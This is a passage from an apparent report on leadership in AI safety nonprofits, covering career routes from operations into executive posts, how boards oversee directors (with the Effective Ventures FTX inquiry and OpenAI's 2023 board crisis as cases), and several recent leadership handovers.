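Three of the ten executives in the table came through operations, but the share across the field is almost certainly lower. The Center for Humane Technology is in the table because its COO became director, and it is only partly an AI safety organization. Without it, two of nine came through operations, one of them at BERI. The table omits Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research, which would probably lower the share further because researchers founded all three. It also omits PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, because its leaders may have changed since 2024.

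The entry for CAIS is open to question because in 2025 CAIS named Dan Hendrycks, a researcher, as its executive director. Counting him as the head instead of Kim would add one entry to research and leave the number from operations unchanged.

Founders lead five of the ten organizations: MATS, FAR.AI, Kairos, ARI and Russell's center. Nobody at those five has yet had a chance to succeed the founder. Of the other five heads, three came through operations, or two of four excluding the Center for Humane Technology. These numbers are far too small to give a rate, but they suggest that an operations leader's chances depend less on how many heads are researchers today than on whom organizations choose when their founders leave.

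The choice of leader may depend on what the organization does. IAPS needed someone who could work with government and picked a former official. It also promoted Zoe Williams to managing director, in charge of day-to-day operations, a job close to the one Bourgon had at MIRI before 2023. At MIRI and PIBBSS, the operations leader rose while someone else continued to guide the research. An operations candidate is probably easier to accept when a respected researcher is staying.

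### Ways in and up

The most obvious route is to join early, because a small organization has many problems that nobody is responsible for and few people to take them on. Kairos may offer such openings now. It had three staff in January 2026, and *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* advertises ten roles. If Kairos fills them, some of the early staff will probably have to become managers.

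Another way into an executive post is to co-found an organization with a researcher. Karl Berzins, FAR.AI's COO, co-founded it, and Christian Smith co-founded MATS after working in operations at several organizations. A co-founder has standing with colleagues that an operations hire might need years to earn, though a co-founder's title can still change. MATS listed Smith as co-executive director earlier in 2026, but he is now COO and Kidd is the sole chief executive.

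People also move sideways into roles that are closer to decisions about strategy or grants but are not the top post. Ryan Fugate was director of operations at GovAI before joining a large funder in June 2025, where he became chief of staff for AI governance and policy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ryan Fugate*. The chief of staff at MATS was previously a research manager there, and before that spent a decade building and leading science and research teams at Uber.

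Insiders also compete with experienced outsiders for the posts just below the top. CAIS hired Josué Estrada, a leader from philanthropy and technology, as chief operating officer (*Josué Estrada Joins Center for AI Safety as Chief Operating Officer*). It filled another senior operations post with Phil Lau, who had most recently been COO of a design and development agency (*Center for AI Safety Names Former Google Executive Phil Lau Vice President*, 2026). Hiring from outside may give an employer better systems sooner, but it leaves fewer chances of promotion for its own operations staff.

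The routes into entry-level jobs are less clear. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel announcement, calls them "largely informal". One of the panel's speakers, Joping Chai, joined Apollo Research as people and operations manager from outside the field, after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service. Others start in event work. *PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* offered $80,000 to $100,000 for a specialist who would spend about 60% of their time planning events and 40% on general operations.

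Kairos and Constellation launched the Generator Residency in 2026 to try to build a more regular route. They planned a three-month program in Berkeley for 15 to 30 generalists, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. That summer, 27 people came. Residents had a few weeks to meet people in the field and write a project proposal, then carried out their projects, alone or in groups, with a budget and advice from experienced generalists.

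Much of this resembles Bourgon's early career, because residents look for problems that nobody has taken on. For example, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field and found that new managers typically get no training, so he wrote a curriculum and began piloting workshops with Max Dalton. Matt Handzel worked as chief of staff to the founder of a new organization, mostly on recruiting. Eliana Du did the same job for a team leader at Constellation, handling emails and helping search for a chief executive. These residents saw a leader's work up close, but three months is too short to show whether they could manage an organization's budget or staff.

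Kairos and Constellation haven't published placement figures for the residency. They hope most residents who want jobs will be in full-time roles within 12 months of the program's end, so the earliest fair test would be in August 2027. The organizers estimate that 5 to 10 fieldbuilding generalists a year had been finding work through existing programs. If 14 of the 27 residents found full-time roles, that would exceed this estimate, though some of them would have found jobs anyway. It may take a decade to learn whether any of the residents will lead an organization.

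### People who stalled, left or changed direction

Everyone in the operations rows of the table reached an executive post, so their careers can't show how likely that outcome was. Other operations staff may have fixed just as many neglected problems, handled the budget and stood in for the director without ever becoming director. MATS lists at least ten operations staff, below a chief executive and a COO who both co-founded it. Even if all of them are excellent, few can reach the top posts there.

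Staff pages make this worse because they usually drop people who leave. When MIRI announced Bourgon's promotion in 2023, it also announced two senior outside hires, a research manager and a communications manager. Neither is on its 2026 staff list. The research manager, Lisa Thiergart, founded and led MIRI's technical governance team, starting in February 2024. MIRI now describes her as a former research lead. She may well have left for something better, but a reader who saw only the current list would think MIRI's managers nearly always stay.

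Some people leave executive posts for other roles. Bernath is now operations director at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and sits on FAR.AI's board. A research manager at MATS previously led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress. People may make such moves because they prefer running operations or helping researchers to raising money, so the moves are not necessarily steps down.

Archived staff pages would allow a fairer count. A researcher could list everyone who worked in operations at these organizations in 2020, say, and find out who now leads one, who stayed in operations and who left the field. The researcher would also need to ask them whether they had wanted to lead.

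As COO of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, Amy Willey Labenz began repairing the organization and did much of what Bourgon later did. But Luke Muehlhauser, a recent intern, became its leader in 2011, though Labenz may not have wanted the post.

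## How boards oversee executive directors

An executive director works for a board that can dismiss them. A nonprofit board usually has 3 to 10 members, most of whom have other jobs. They meet every few months to hear updates and approve whatever the staff bring them, and many employees never speak to a board member. Members can go years without a hard decision, then have to make several in a week because a donor has collapsed financially or they no longer believe what the director tells them.

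### What the law expects

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who also ran a nonprofit with more than 1,000 employees, testified to a jury in May 2026 about what nonprofit boards do. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said board members oversee the people running a nonprofit but don't manage it themselves, and owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. They choose the chief executive and evaluate that person's work, and he thought it appropriate for them to dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

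For England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) lists what the courts look for when they review a decision by trustees. Trustees must act within their powers, in good faith and only for the charity. They must inform themselves sufficiently, consider relevant factors, ignore irrelevant ones, and manage conflicts of interest. Their decision must also be one a reasonable board could have made. Trustees can meet these standards and still make honest mistakes, but a trustee who approves a budget without reading it has failed to inform herself, even if the budget is sound.

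A conflict of interest arises when a trustee could gain personally from a decision or owes loyalty to another organization that the decision affects. The usual remedy is for the trustee to disclose the connection and then recuse themselves, which means staying out of both the discussion and the vote.

### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky argues in *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* that most boards are badly placed to do any of this. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, sat on five boards, including Open Philanthropy's, when he wrote the essay. He starts from the view that one person should be in charge of each thing, with the power to make decisions, enough time, clear responsibility, and consequences if it goes badly. The chief executive of an ordinary company has all four, but a nonprofit board has only the power.

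A majority of the board can vote to dismiss the executive director, close the organization, or add and remove board members. Yet members may spend only a few hours a year on board work. The whole board is responsible for the organization, but often nobody has decided which member reads the accounts or finds out whether staff trust the director, so each can assume that someone else is doing it.

Success is also harder to define than in a company, where board members know they are supposed to increase its financial value. Two trustees of an AI safety nonprofit could judge the same executive director quite differently if one cares about published research and the other about legislation. Finally, a nonprofit has no shareholders who can replace its board, and usually only the board itself can remove a member.

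Karnofsky says boards in this position tend either to meddle in everything or to approve whatever the director proposes. Much of what they know comes from the director, who also sets much of the agenda, so they mostly judge the director's performance by the director's own account of it.

He gives no real examples because they would identify organizations he has worked with, so readers have to trust his account of his experience. At least one organization fits that account, the Singularity Institute, which had no functioning board until 2010.

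### What he would change

Karnofsky wants boards to concentrate on a few duties and otherwise stay out of the way. The most important is evaluating the chief executive. The others are deciding who sits on the board, guarding against agreements that would reduce its powers, and watching for risks of damage that a future chief executive couldn't undo. He gives rough thresholds for the last two, such as a financial decision that makes running out of money at least 10 percentage points more likely, a transfer of a third of the organization's assets to a body the board doesn't control, or a doubling of the workforce. By these thresholds, BlueDot Impact's rapid growth in 2026 was a matter for its board.

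He uses the investor Reid Hoffman's traffic-light scheme to describe when a board should step in. On green, the chief executive decides and the board advises. On yellow, the board has doubts about the chief executive, and Hoffman thinks members should immediately agree on how long this stage will last and what would end it. Otherwise the chief executive has to keep leading while the board can't decide whether to replace them. On red, the board knows it needs a new chief executive.

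Several of Karnofsky's other remedies are meant to get members information that hasn't come through the director:

- One member acts as staff liaison, talking to employees regularly and in confidence.
- A member interviews the people who report to the director and writes a regular performance review.
- Every meeting includes a session without the director or other staff. If someone has to request it, the request itself sounds like a complaint.
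- A chair or lead director who isn't an employee makes sure these things happen.

He admits that staff often hold back with a board member, even when promised anonymity. He also recommends that boards review their own performance, though he has seen very little of this.

His test for a board member is whether they would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would help the mission. Celebrities with no time fail this test, as do people who value their friendship with the chief executive more than the organization. He wouldn't bother with most of this for a year-old nonprofit with three employees. A board of two or three people the founder trusts seems fine to him there, provided they would dismiss the founder if that were right.

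### Funders, founders and elected boards

When Karnofsky posted the essay on LessWrong, one reader objected that boards aren't the only check on leaders, because a large funder of a small organization has enormous power over it and often investigates it thoroughly. This is clearly true in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving funds so much of the work. But a funder has the most influence when a grant is up for renewal, which may be three years away. And if a funder refuses to pay for a bad director, the board still has to find a better one.

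The same reader pointed out that many organizations start as one person's project and would probably close soon after that person left, so replacing the founder isn't a real option. The board's job is then to notice when donors would want the organization to close, and to pass on the remaining money in an orderly way. This is difficult because the founder usually picked the board. Founders can also be slow to conclude that their organization should close, as Nick Bostrom says he was at the Future of Humanity Institute.

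A nonprofit founder who agreed with Karnofsky said that the board of a healthy organization faces an extremely important decision perhaps once every three to five years. When one comes up, members probably lack the information to make it, so they have to delay or guess. The founder spends a significant amount of time keeping members engaged so that they'll be ready. This helps, but the director still controls what the board knows.

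Another reader suggested electing boards. National EA associations in countries such as France, Norway and Germany let their members elect the board every year or two, so someone outside the board can remove a trustee. This would be harder at an AI safety research group, which has no obvious membership to vote.

### When the board only reacts

David Manheim, who founded the research nonprofit ALTER, has described a board meeting that went well, but in which the board set no direction. Most members came, and they had read the materials and asked sensible questions about his plans for the year. They commented on the priorities he had already chosen but didn't weigh them against each other.

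His funders didn't set direction either. They earmark grants for broad areas such as AI policy, but he chooses where ALTER applies, and the money rarely determines which projects he pursues. Manheim therefore had a lot of control that nobody had explicitly given him.

Manheim thinks the founder of a research nonprofit naturally sets its agenda, because the hard part is judging which questions are worth asking. He thinks a board should matter more at a hospital or aid agency, where the purpose is stable and the main dangers are operational. He worries that everyone may have a say in the strategy without anyone being answerable for whether it worked. A reader suggested that he ask the board to delegate the decisions to him in writing. Manheim replied that setting direction was certainly his job and that he didn't blame the board for the lack of clarity, but he thought boards could be useful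 in more ways than Karnofsky allows.

Other advisers disagree about this too. Someone setting up a board for the Center for AI Policy compared several guides and found that BoardSource, which advises nonprofits, wants boards to help set the vision. In another guide, trustees are mainly advisers, and the most important criterion for choosing them is that they are very unlikely to misuse their power to replace the director.

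A review of possible reforms at EA organizations, based on conversations with board members and staff, found no consensus on what to change first. According to the review, a trustee should expect to give at least two hours a month once an organization has about five staff. That minimum adds up to 24 hours a year, while a full-time director works nearly 2,000, so even a conscientious trustee depends on other people's summaries. Two organizations with about 40 staff or more estimated that supporting the board took roughly 6 and 20 hours of staff time a month.

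The review recommends renewable fixed terms because they prompt everyone to ask whether a member should continue. It also suggests that trustees hear from junior staff through interviews or office hours, and that members with a conflict of interest leave the room for discussions as well as votes. Many of the people consulted wanted a trustee with financial or legal expertise. Karnofsky is less enthusiastic about this because an organization can hire an expert to advise it. He would reserve seats for people whose expertise helps them judge the chief executive.

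### Effective Ventures after FTX

When its donor FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, Effective Ventures had one trustee who was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another who was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's grantmaking fund. According to the Charity Commission, the UK charity then held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related bodies. The charity reported the matter eight days after the bankruptcy, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later.

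The trustees excluded the two conflicted members from decisions and discussions about FTX's bankruptcy and set the FTX money aside. They also obtained a defense from the National Crime Agency, a formal protection for people who have to deal with money they suspect is criminal. After taking independent legal advice, the charity returned about $4.2 million. The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly.

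Its findings about the years before the collapse were more critical. New trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The charity's governing document had rules about conflicts, but nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognize one. As a result, it wasn't always clear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. As its income grew, the charity didn't follow its financial policies or review them regularly, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

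The Charity Commission found no evidence that conflicts of interest over the FTX money went unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Both connected trustees resigned during the inquiry. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report, accurately, as a finding of no wrongdoing. The Commission's head of investigations said the charity was now on a surer footing.

As Karnofsky predicts, the board neglected routine jobs that no particular trustee had to do, which seemed harmless while the money was coming in. Recusal worked in the emergency because enough trustees had no connection to FTX. But the case counts against Karnofsky's suggestion that major funders can make good board members because they care whether the mission succeeds. A funder's representative may care a great deal and still leave other trustees unsure whose interests he is serving.

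### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal last. At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, including the company behind ChatGPT, and its duty was to the mission, not to investors. The board could dismiss Altman without anyone else's permission, and it did so on November 17, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Fortune, 2023).

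Some of the directors explained their decision under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that the dispute with Sam Altman began when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, confided his concerns to Helen Toner. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Toner described a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Altman rejected the accusation and told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

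If the directors were right, this was a severe case of the information problem. They oversaw the organization part-time, and their main source of information was the person they had come to distrust.

The dismissal was reversed within five days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quit in protest. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, pushed for Altman's return, and the second, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Murati has also testified that Altman undermined her and didn't always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

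Employees also protested. Sutskever had thought about his concerns for about a year but then signed a letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Satya Nadella, chief executive of OpenAI investor Microsoft, was instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing a new nonprofit board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Toner and McCauley left the board.

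Legally, the directors could have refused to back down, but they couldn't make employees stay or investors keep supporting the company. Without those employees and investors, the board would have controlled very little.

The board had also prepared badly. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events, found that the board hadn't realized the dismissal would destabilize the company and hadn't let Altman respond to its concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Shear's threat suggests that the board hadn't made its case even to the person it had just appointed. A written explanation and a successor who had already agreed with it might have helped. But directors who think a chief executive is misleading them have a reason not to warn him, since a warning gives him time to organize support.

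WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct didn't require the board to remove him.

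That conclusion doesn't settle whether the board was entitled to remove him. A board can reasonably dismiss a leader it no longer trusts, even if it can't prove misconduct. Schizer testified that a board shouldn't accept incomplete or unreliable information from a chief executive, though Musk's lawyers were paying him and had asked him to assume their version of the facts. The review wasn't fully independent either, because Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw it (OpenAI, 2023), both belonged to the new board.

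KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about the board's firing of Sam Altman.

An AI safety nonprofit could face the same situation on a smaller scale. If its main funder and its five best researchers would follow the director to a new organization, the board could still dismiss the director, but the nonprofit would have little left besides its name and the money already in its bank account.

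### OpenAI's board since then

The new board began with Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo. In March 2024, OpenAI returned Altman to the board and added three people with experience leading large organizations, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new members lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

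OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company and can appoint and replace all of its directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors in June 2026: Taylor as chair, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All but Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee, also sat on the company's board.

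In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that the bank chiefs David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY were joining its own board and the company's. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. In September, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. Like Kolter, he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

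The OpenAI Foundation has eleven directors, assuming nobody has left since June, and nine of them are also voting members of the company's board. OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids fragmented governance. But if the Foundation ever had to consider replacing the company's board, most of its directors would be deciding whether to replace themselves.

### Trustees, funders and friends

Christiano's appointment illustrates how few people there are to choose from. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI. The recusal deals with the conflict properly, but the government loses his help with the work he knows best.

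The same thing happens on a smaller scale at AI safety nonprofits, where one person may be a trustee of one organization, a grantmaker to a second and an old colleague of the director of a third. The review of EA boards lists several problems with this. People hesitate to criticize someone who might later decide on their grant or job application. A scandal involving one person affects every board they sit on. Someone with several roles also has to remember which organization told them what, and owes loyalty to both organizations when their interests differ.

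The review expresses more concern about organizations depending on one funder than about that funder having a board seat. Coefficient Giving provided most of the money for some EA organizations, so it could force a change of leader by threatening to stop funding them. At the time, its current or former staff also made up a large part of the boards of Effective Ventures in the US and UK, so the funder and the board were hardly separate checks.

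Recusal can leave a small board with very few members to make a decision. Suppose a board has five members, including the executive director and two employees of the main funder. When the board discusses whether to accept that funder's conditions for a new grant, the two employees should leave. If the conditions affect the director's salary, the director should leave too. That leaves two people to decide, and if they disagree, there is no majority.

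Employees who vote on the board create a similar problem, because they help oversee the director they report to. The review weakly recommends against giving board seats to employees other than the director. MIRI's board, which includes Soares and Yudkowsky, comes close to this arrangement.

Friendship is harder to manage than a job or a grant, because disclosure forms may not cover it and a trustee can't recuse herself from every decision about a friend's organization. The review found that people with fewer ties to EA are less willing to put in the time, which makes it harder to avoid this problem by recruiting trustees from outside the field. US charities may pay trustees, and Rethink Priorities has tried this so that busy people can do serious board work. One of Karnofsky's readers proposed a shared pool of trained trustees whom the main funders trust. That might raise the standard of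 boards, but it would also put the same few funder-approved people on more of them.

### What to ask before accepting the top post

A candidate for executive director can find out about most of these problems before accepting the job. Useful questions for the board include:

- Who can vote to dismiss the director, and what ties do they have to the founder, the main funder and each other?
- When did the board last review a director's performance, and whom did it interview?
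- Which decisions need its approval, such as new hires, unbudgeted spending or a change of strategy?
- How do members hear from staff other than the director?
- When did a member last recuse themselves, and who was left to decide?
- How much of next year's budget depends on one funder, and has that funder said whether it will continue under a new director?
- If members began to doubt the director, would they say so, and how long would the director have to put things right?

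An incoming director would do well to ask each board member these questions separately. If one trustee thinks the board sets strategy and another thinks it only advises, the director will face conflicting expectations. A founder who plans to stay on the board deserves a longer conversation, ideally about a specific disagreement and who would have had the final say.

The candidate should also read the latest accounts, any problems an auditor raised, and the minutes of the last few meetings. Minutes that record only unanimous approvals may mean everything is going well, or that nobody is checking. The previous director may be able to say which. Any agreement about what the director can decide alone should be in writing, since the trustees who made it may have left by the time it matters.

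## How leadership has changed hands

Between January 2023 and October 2026, five organizations in or near AI safety changed leaders and published enough about the change to allow comparison. Two of them, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and Rethink Priorities, also work outside AI. CEA runs conferences and an online forum for the effective altruism movement, and Rethink Priorities also studies animal welfare and global health. The other three are the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which tries to keep advanced AI from causing suffering on an enormous scale.

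| Organization | Who left, and why | Who took over | Who chose them | Time taken | Interim | From inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEA, 2023 | Max Dalton, executive director, for his mental health | Zachary Robinson | Board, on a committee's advice | 11 months | Ben West | No, but he ran a parent charity |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Peter Wildeford, joint chief executive, to work on AI | Marcus Davis, alone | Not stated | No gap | None | Yes |
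| CLR, 2025 | Jesse Clifton, executive director, who had come to doubt its strategy | Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor | Not stated | No gap | Taylor, for research | Yes |
| CAIS, 2026 | Nobody, as the post was new | Devin Kim, president | Not stated | Not stated | None | No |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026 | David Norman, managing director, for reasons not stated | Brigit Goebelbecker, first chief executive | Trustees | Over 4 months from the application deadline | None announced | No |

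### Eleven months at CEA

Dalton resigned around the end of January 2023, after about four years in charge. He had loved building a team, but after the donor FTX collapsed in November 2022, he mostly dealt with lawyers, media attention and strategic uncertainty, and his hours were long and unpredictable. He thought he was less good at this work, and he was afraid of burning out with no handover. He wanted to leave at once, so his colleague Ben West became "transition coordinator". According to *Transitioning to an advisory role* (2023), West would do only the minimum required of a director and start a search, because choosing even an interim director might take a while.

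In April West became interim managing director, with no fixed end date. He wrote in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Ben West appointed as Interim Managing Director* (2023) that CEA needed someone who could commit to four years or more, and that he couldn't. The boards of CEA's parent charities, Effective Ventures UK and US, put Dalton and two others in charge of the search for an executive director. *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director* (Dalton, Hutchinson and Zabel, 2023) puts a compelling strategy for CEA first among the things they wanted, ahead of management experience.

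Dalton's *Progress report on CEA's search for a new CEO* (2023) describes the search that followed in unusual detail. By the end of August, the committee had received more than 400 nominations, approached more than 150 people, spoken to about 60 and received over 25 applications. Around 20 applicants had begun writing a strategy for CEA, and the committee was looking closely at fewer than five. It had decided against an open call for applications, partly because the strongest candidates have little time and a personal approach shows them that the process is worth their time. About half of the people it approached had strong ties to EA, and about 15% had led an organization at least as large as CEA.

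Dalton also described what went wrong. The committee had tested an early task on people with much less experience than the real candidates, so the task revealed less than he had hoped. Standardized emails made some of the best candidates feel less valued. But he found reference calls very informative and was glad to have made them early, whereas most employers leave them until the end.

A reader asked why no experienced executive recruiter had run the search. An adviser to the committee replied that outside firms had often been unhelpful or even harmful when EA organizations hired them for decisions that needed a lot of context, and gave the example of HR consultants who assumed that employers and staff were adversaries. The adviser conceded that a search firm might have helped assess candidates. The reader thought EA organizations should practice working with outsiders even when it brings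 no immediate benefit. The adviser mostly agreed but said that the urgent hire always takes priority.

The Centre for Effective Altruism announced its new chief executive on December 28, 2023, in *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*. Robinson was already chief executive of Effective Ventures US, whose board made the final choice, and he recused himself throughout. One critic called him the obvious candidate from the start and thought the committee had wasted the other applicants' time. A committee member partly agreed, saying that Robinson had been among their top 5 to 10 names at the beginning and that they had probably spent too long on the process. But the member added that they hadn't known some of the other finalists when they started, so the wide search could easily have ended differently.

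That defense seems right about the nominations but less convincing about the 20 strategy documents. A committee can seek nominations widely and still assess its first few favorites before asking the other candidates for unpaid work.

Another reader liked Robinson but worried because he had worked at Open Philanthropy, CEA's main funder, and was a trustee of the trust that helps choose the directors of the AI company Anthropic. The reader thought friendships at the funder could make it harder for the board to remove him if he turned out to be a poor fit.

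### Interim leaders

West was initially meant to keep CEA running for a few weeks, but he led it for about a year, until Robinson started in February 2024. An interim leader gives a board time to search properly, but someone who expects to leave can't credibly promise funders or senior recruits much about the following year.

Some boards use an interim period as a trial. Sjir Hoeijmakers stood in as leader of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, before its boards and a search committee gave him the permanent post (*Announcing Sjir Hoeijmakers as the new CEO of Giving What We Can*). MIRI also gave Malo Bourgon a trial of several months. A board learns more from watching someone do the job than from interviews, though other candidates may assume the decision has already been made.

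Taking an interim leader from a neighboring organization creates a vacancy there. Neither Effective Ventures charity had a chief executive before FTX collapsed, according to *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*. The British charity then appointed Howie Lempel, who led 80,000 Hours, as interim chief executive, so 80,000 Hours needed an interim leader too. *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* reports that Lempel was joining Open Philanthropy instead of returning to 80,000 Hours, where Brenton Mayer continued as interim chief executive. Robinson had left Open Philanthropy to run the American charity, which had to recruit again when he moved to CEA.

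The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an interim director between two permanent ones. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that the interim director was replacing the founding director, whom the government had promoted. Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser on AI, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

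### A research head and a managing head

Cook and Taylor took over from Clifton at CLR, Cook as managing director and Taylor as interim research director. Clifton had become convinced that nobody can tell whether work on these risks reduces or increases expected suffering. CLR's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not, so he didn't think he should lead. Cook and Taylor had both joined CLR through its summer fellowship, and each was already leading a team.

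Taylor had initially said she would take four months to decide whether to stay, and she left in August 2025. Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) reported that Cook remained managing director, that Niels Warncke was leading empirical research, and that staff departures had significantly affected its community building. Cook's promotion probably added to this effect, because he had been running the community team.

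The split is attractive because few people are good at both directing research and running an organization. PIBBSS made a similar choice in 2024. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge has both an academic director and an executive director, and brought in Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Centre on AI Governance, for the executive post (Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Dr Rachel Adams*). But somebody has to decide when the research head wants three more researchers and the managing head thinks the budget allows one, and a part-time board is badly placed to settle such questions every month.

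Perhaps for that reason, some organizations have moved back toward a single leader. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a charity that runs a shared office for AI safety groups, had an operations director and a research director but no chief executive. In February 2025 it advertised for its first chief executive, who would lead five staff and earn £95,000 to £125,000 (London Initiative for Safe AI).

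The Cooperative AI Foundation went through a similar change. Lewis Hammond was once its acting executive director, according to his profile, *Lewis Hammond*. He later served as research director alongside Norman, the managing director. He remains research director under Goebelbecker, but the foundation told candidates for her job that even its understanding of what cooperative AI means might need to change. She and Hammond will have to work out how much of that is a research question.

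Leaders can also share a post without dividing it by function. Davis and Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities and ran it together from 2018, as it grew from two people to more than 60 (Rethink Priorities, 2024). In July 2024 Davis became sole chief executive, a change Rethink Priorities attributed to its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's interests and developments in AI. By contrast, the European AI & Society Fund, a grantmaker, added a second director at the start of a five-year strategy (European AI & Society Fund, *Introducing our new Co-Director*). Co-directors can cover for each other and share the strain that wore Dalton down, but they need to agree on far more than a research head and a managing head do.

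Dan Hendrycks is still executive director of CAIS, but the organization says Kim's new post as president includes leading the research mission and organizational strategy. Kim's chief of staff runs the weekly executive meeting, so Kim probably directs most daily work. CAIS hasn't explained who has the final say when Kim and Hendrycks disagree.

### Who came from outside

Kim was an engineer at Scale AI before becoming an early employee of xAI, where he led work on the tools and infrastructure for training its Grok models. CAIS does not mention Kim having any experience running a nonprofit, but in the same month it hired Phil Lau to oversee operations and programs.

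Josué Estrada, whom CAIS had earlier hired as chief operating officer, had almost the opposite background. He had been chief operating officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropy, and of Salesforce.org, and had held leadership roles at Gap, DHL and Procter & Gamble. CAIS put him in charge of organizational strategy, operations and a new fundraising effort. Kim's duties now overlap with his on strategy, and Lau's overlap with his on operations. *CAIS Newsroom* lists no notice that Estrada has left, so it is unclear how the three jobs fit together.

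Goebelbecker came from outside the foundation but had already worked in the field. She had spent two years on strategy at the AI Security Institute while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). She had also helped launch a cybersecurity program worth more than $100 million in New York and co-founded a nonprofit that brings people into social-impact careers. Her published biography mentions no research on cooperation between AI systems, so the trustees may be relying on Hammond for that.

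Her appointment also shows that a small AI safety organization can use a recruiter, which CEA's adviser had doubted. The foundation advertised openly and had SCHC Advisors screen the applications. Candidates then presented their vision to individual trustees before meeting the whole board. The foundation announced the result 19 weeks after the application deadline. CEA took eight months from its public request for names, but the foundation must also have spent time preparing its search before the deadline. Outsiders can't compare the quality of the two fields of candidates.

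A board can also hire an outsider one level below the top job and promote them after seeing their work, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) did with Jenny Marron.

### What founders do next

Wildeford gave up authority in stages. After Davis became sole chief executive of Rethink Priorities, Wildeford stayed there to work on AI and kept an advisory post at IAPS, which he had co-founded. When Marron took charge of IAPS, Wildeford became its chief strategy officer. He now heads policy at the AI Policy Network, according to MATS's *Peter Wildeford*.

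Other founders become president or join the board. Karl Berzins, FAR.AI's co-founder and former chief operating officer, is now its president, and Boston Nyer is chief operating officer (*Meet the people behind FAR.AI*). At the Future of Life Institute, founder Max Tegmark chairs the board while Anthony Aguirre is president and chief executive (*Our people*). A co-founder of Rethink Charity stepped down as executive director after five years and joined its board to support his successor.

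A founder who stays can introduce the new leader to funders and explain old decisions. But staff who dislike a new policy may still take their complaints to the founder, and a founder on the board can vote to dismiss the successor. Giving the founder a defined project, as Rethink Priorities did, or an end date avoids some of these problems. Dalton advised CEA and helped choose Robinson, then left for a break.

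Former directors can also gain influence at other organizations. The Cooperative AI Foundation has listed Clifton as one of its trustees and as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's original donor.

### Reassuring announcements

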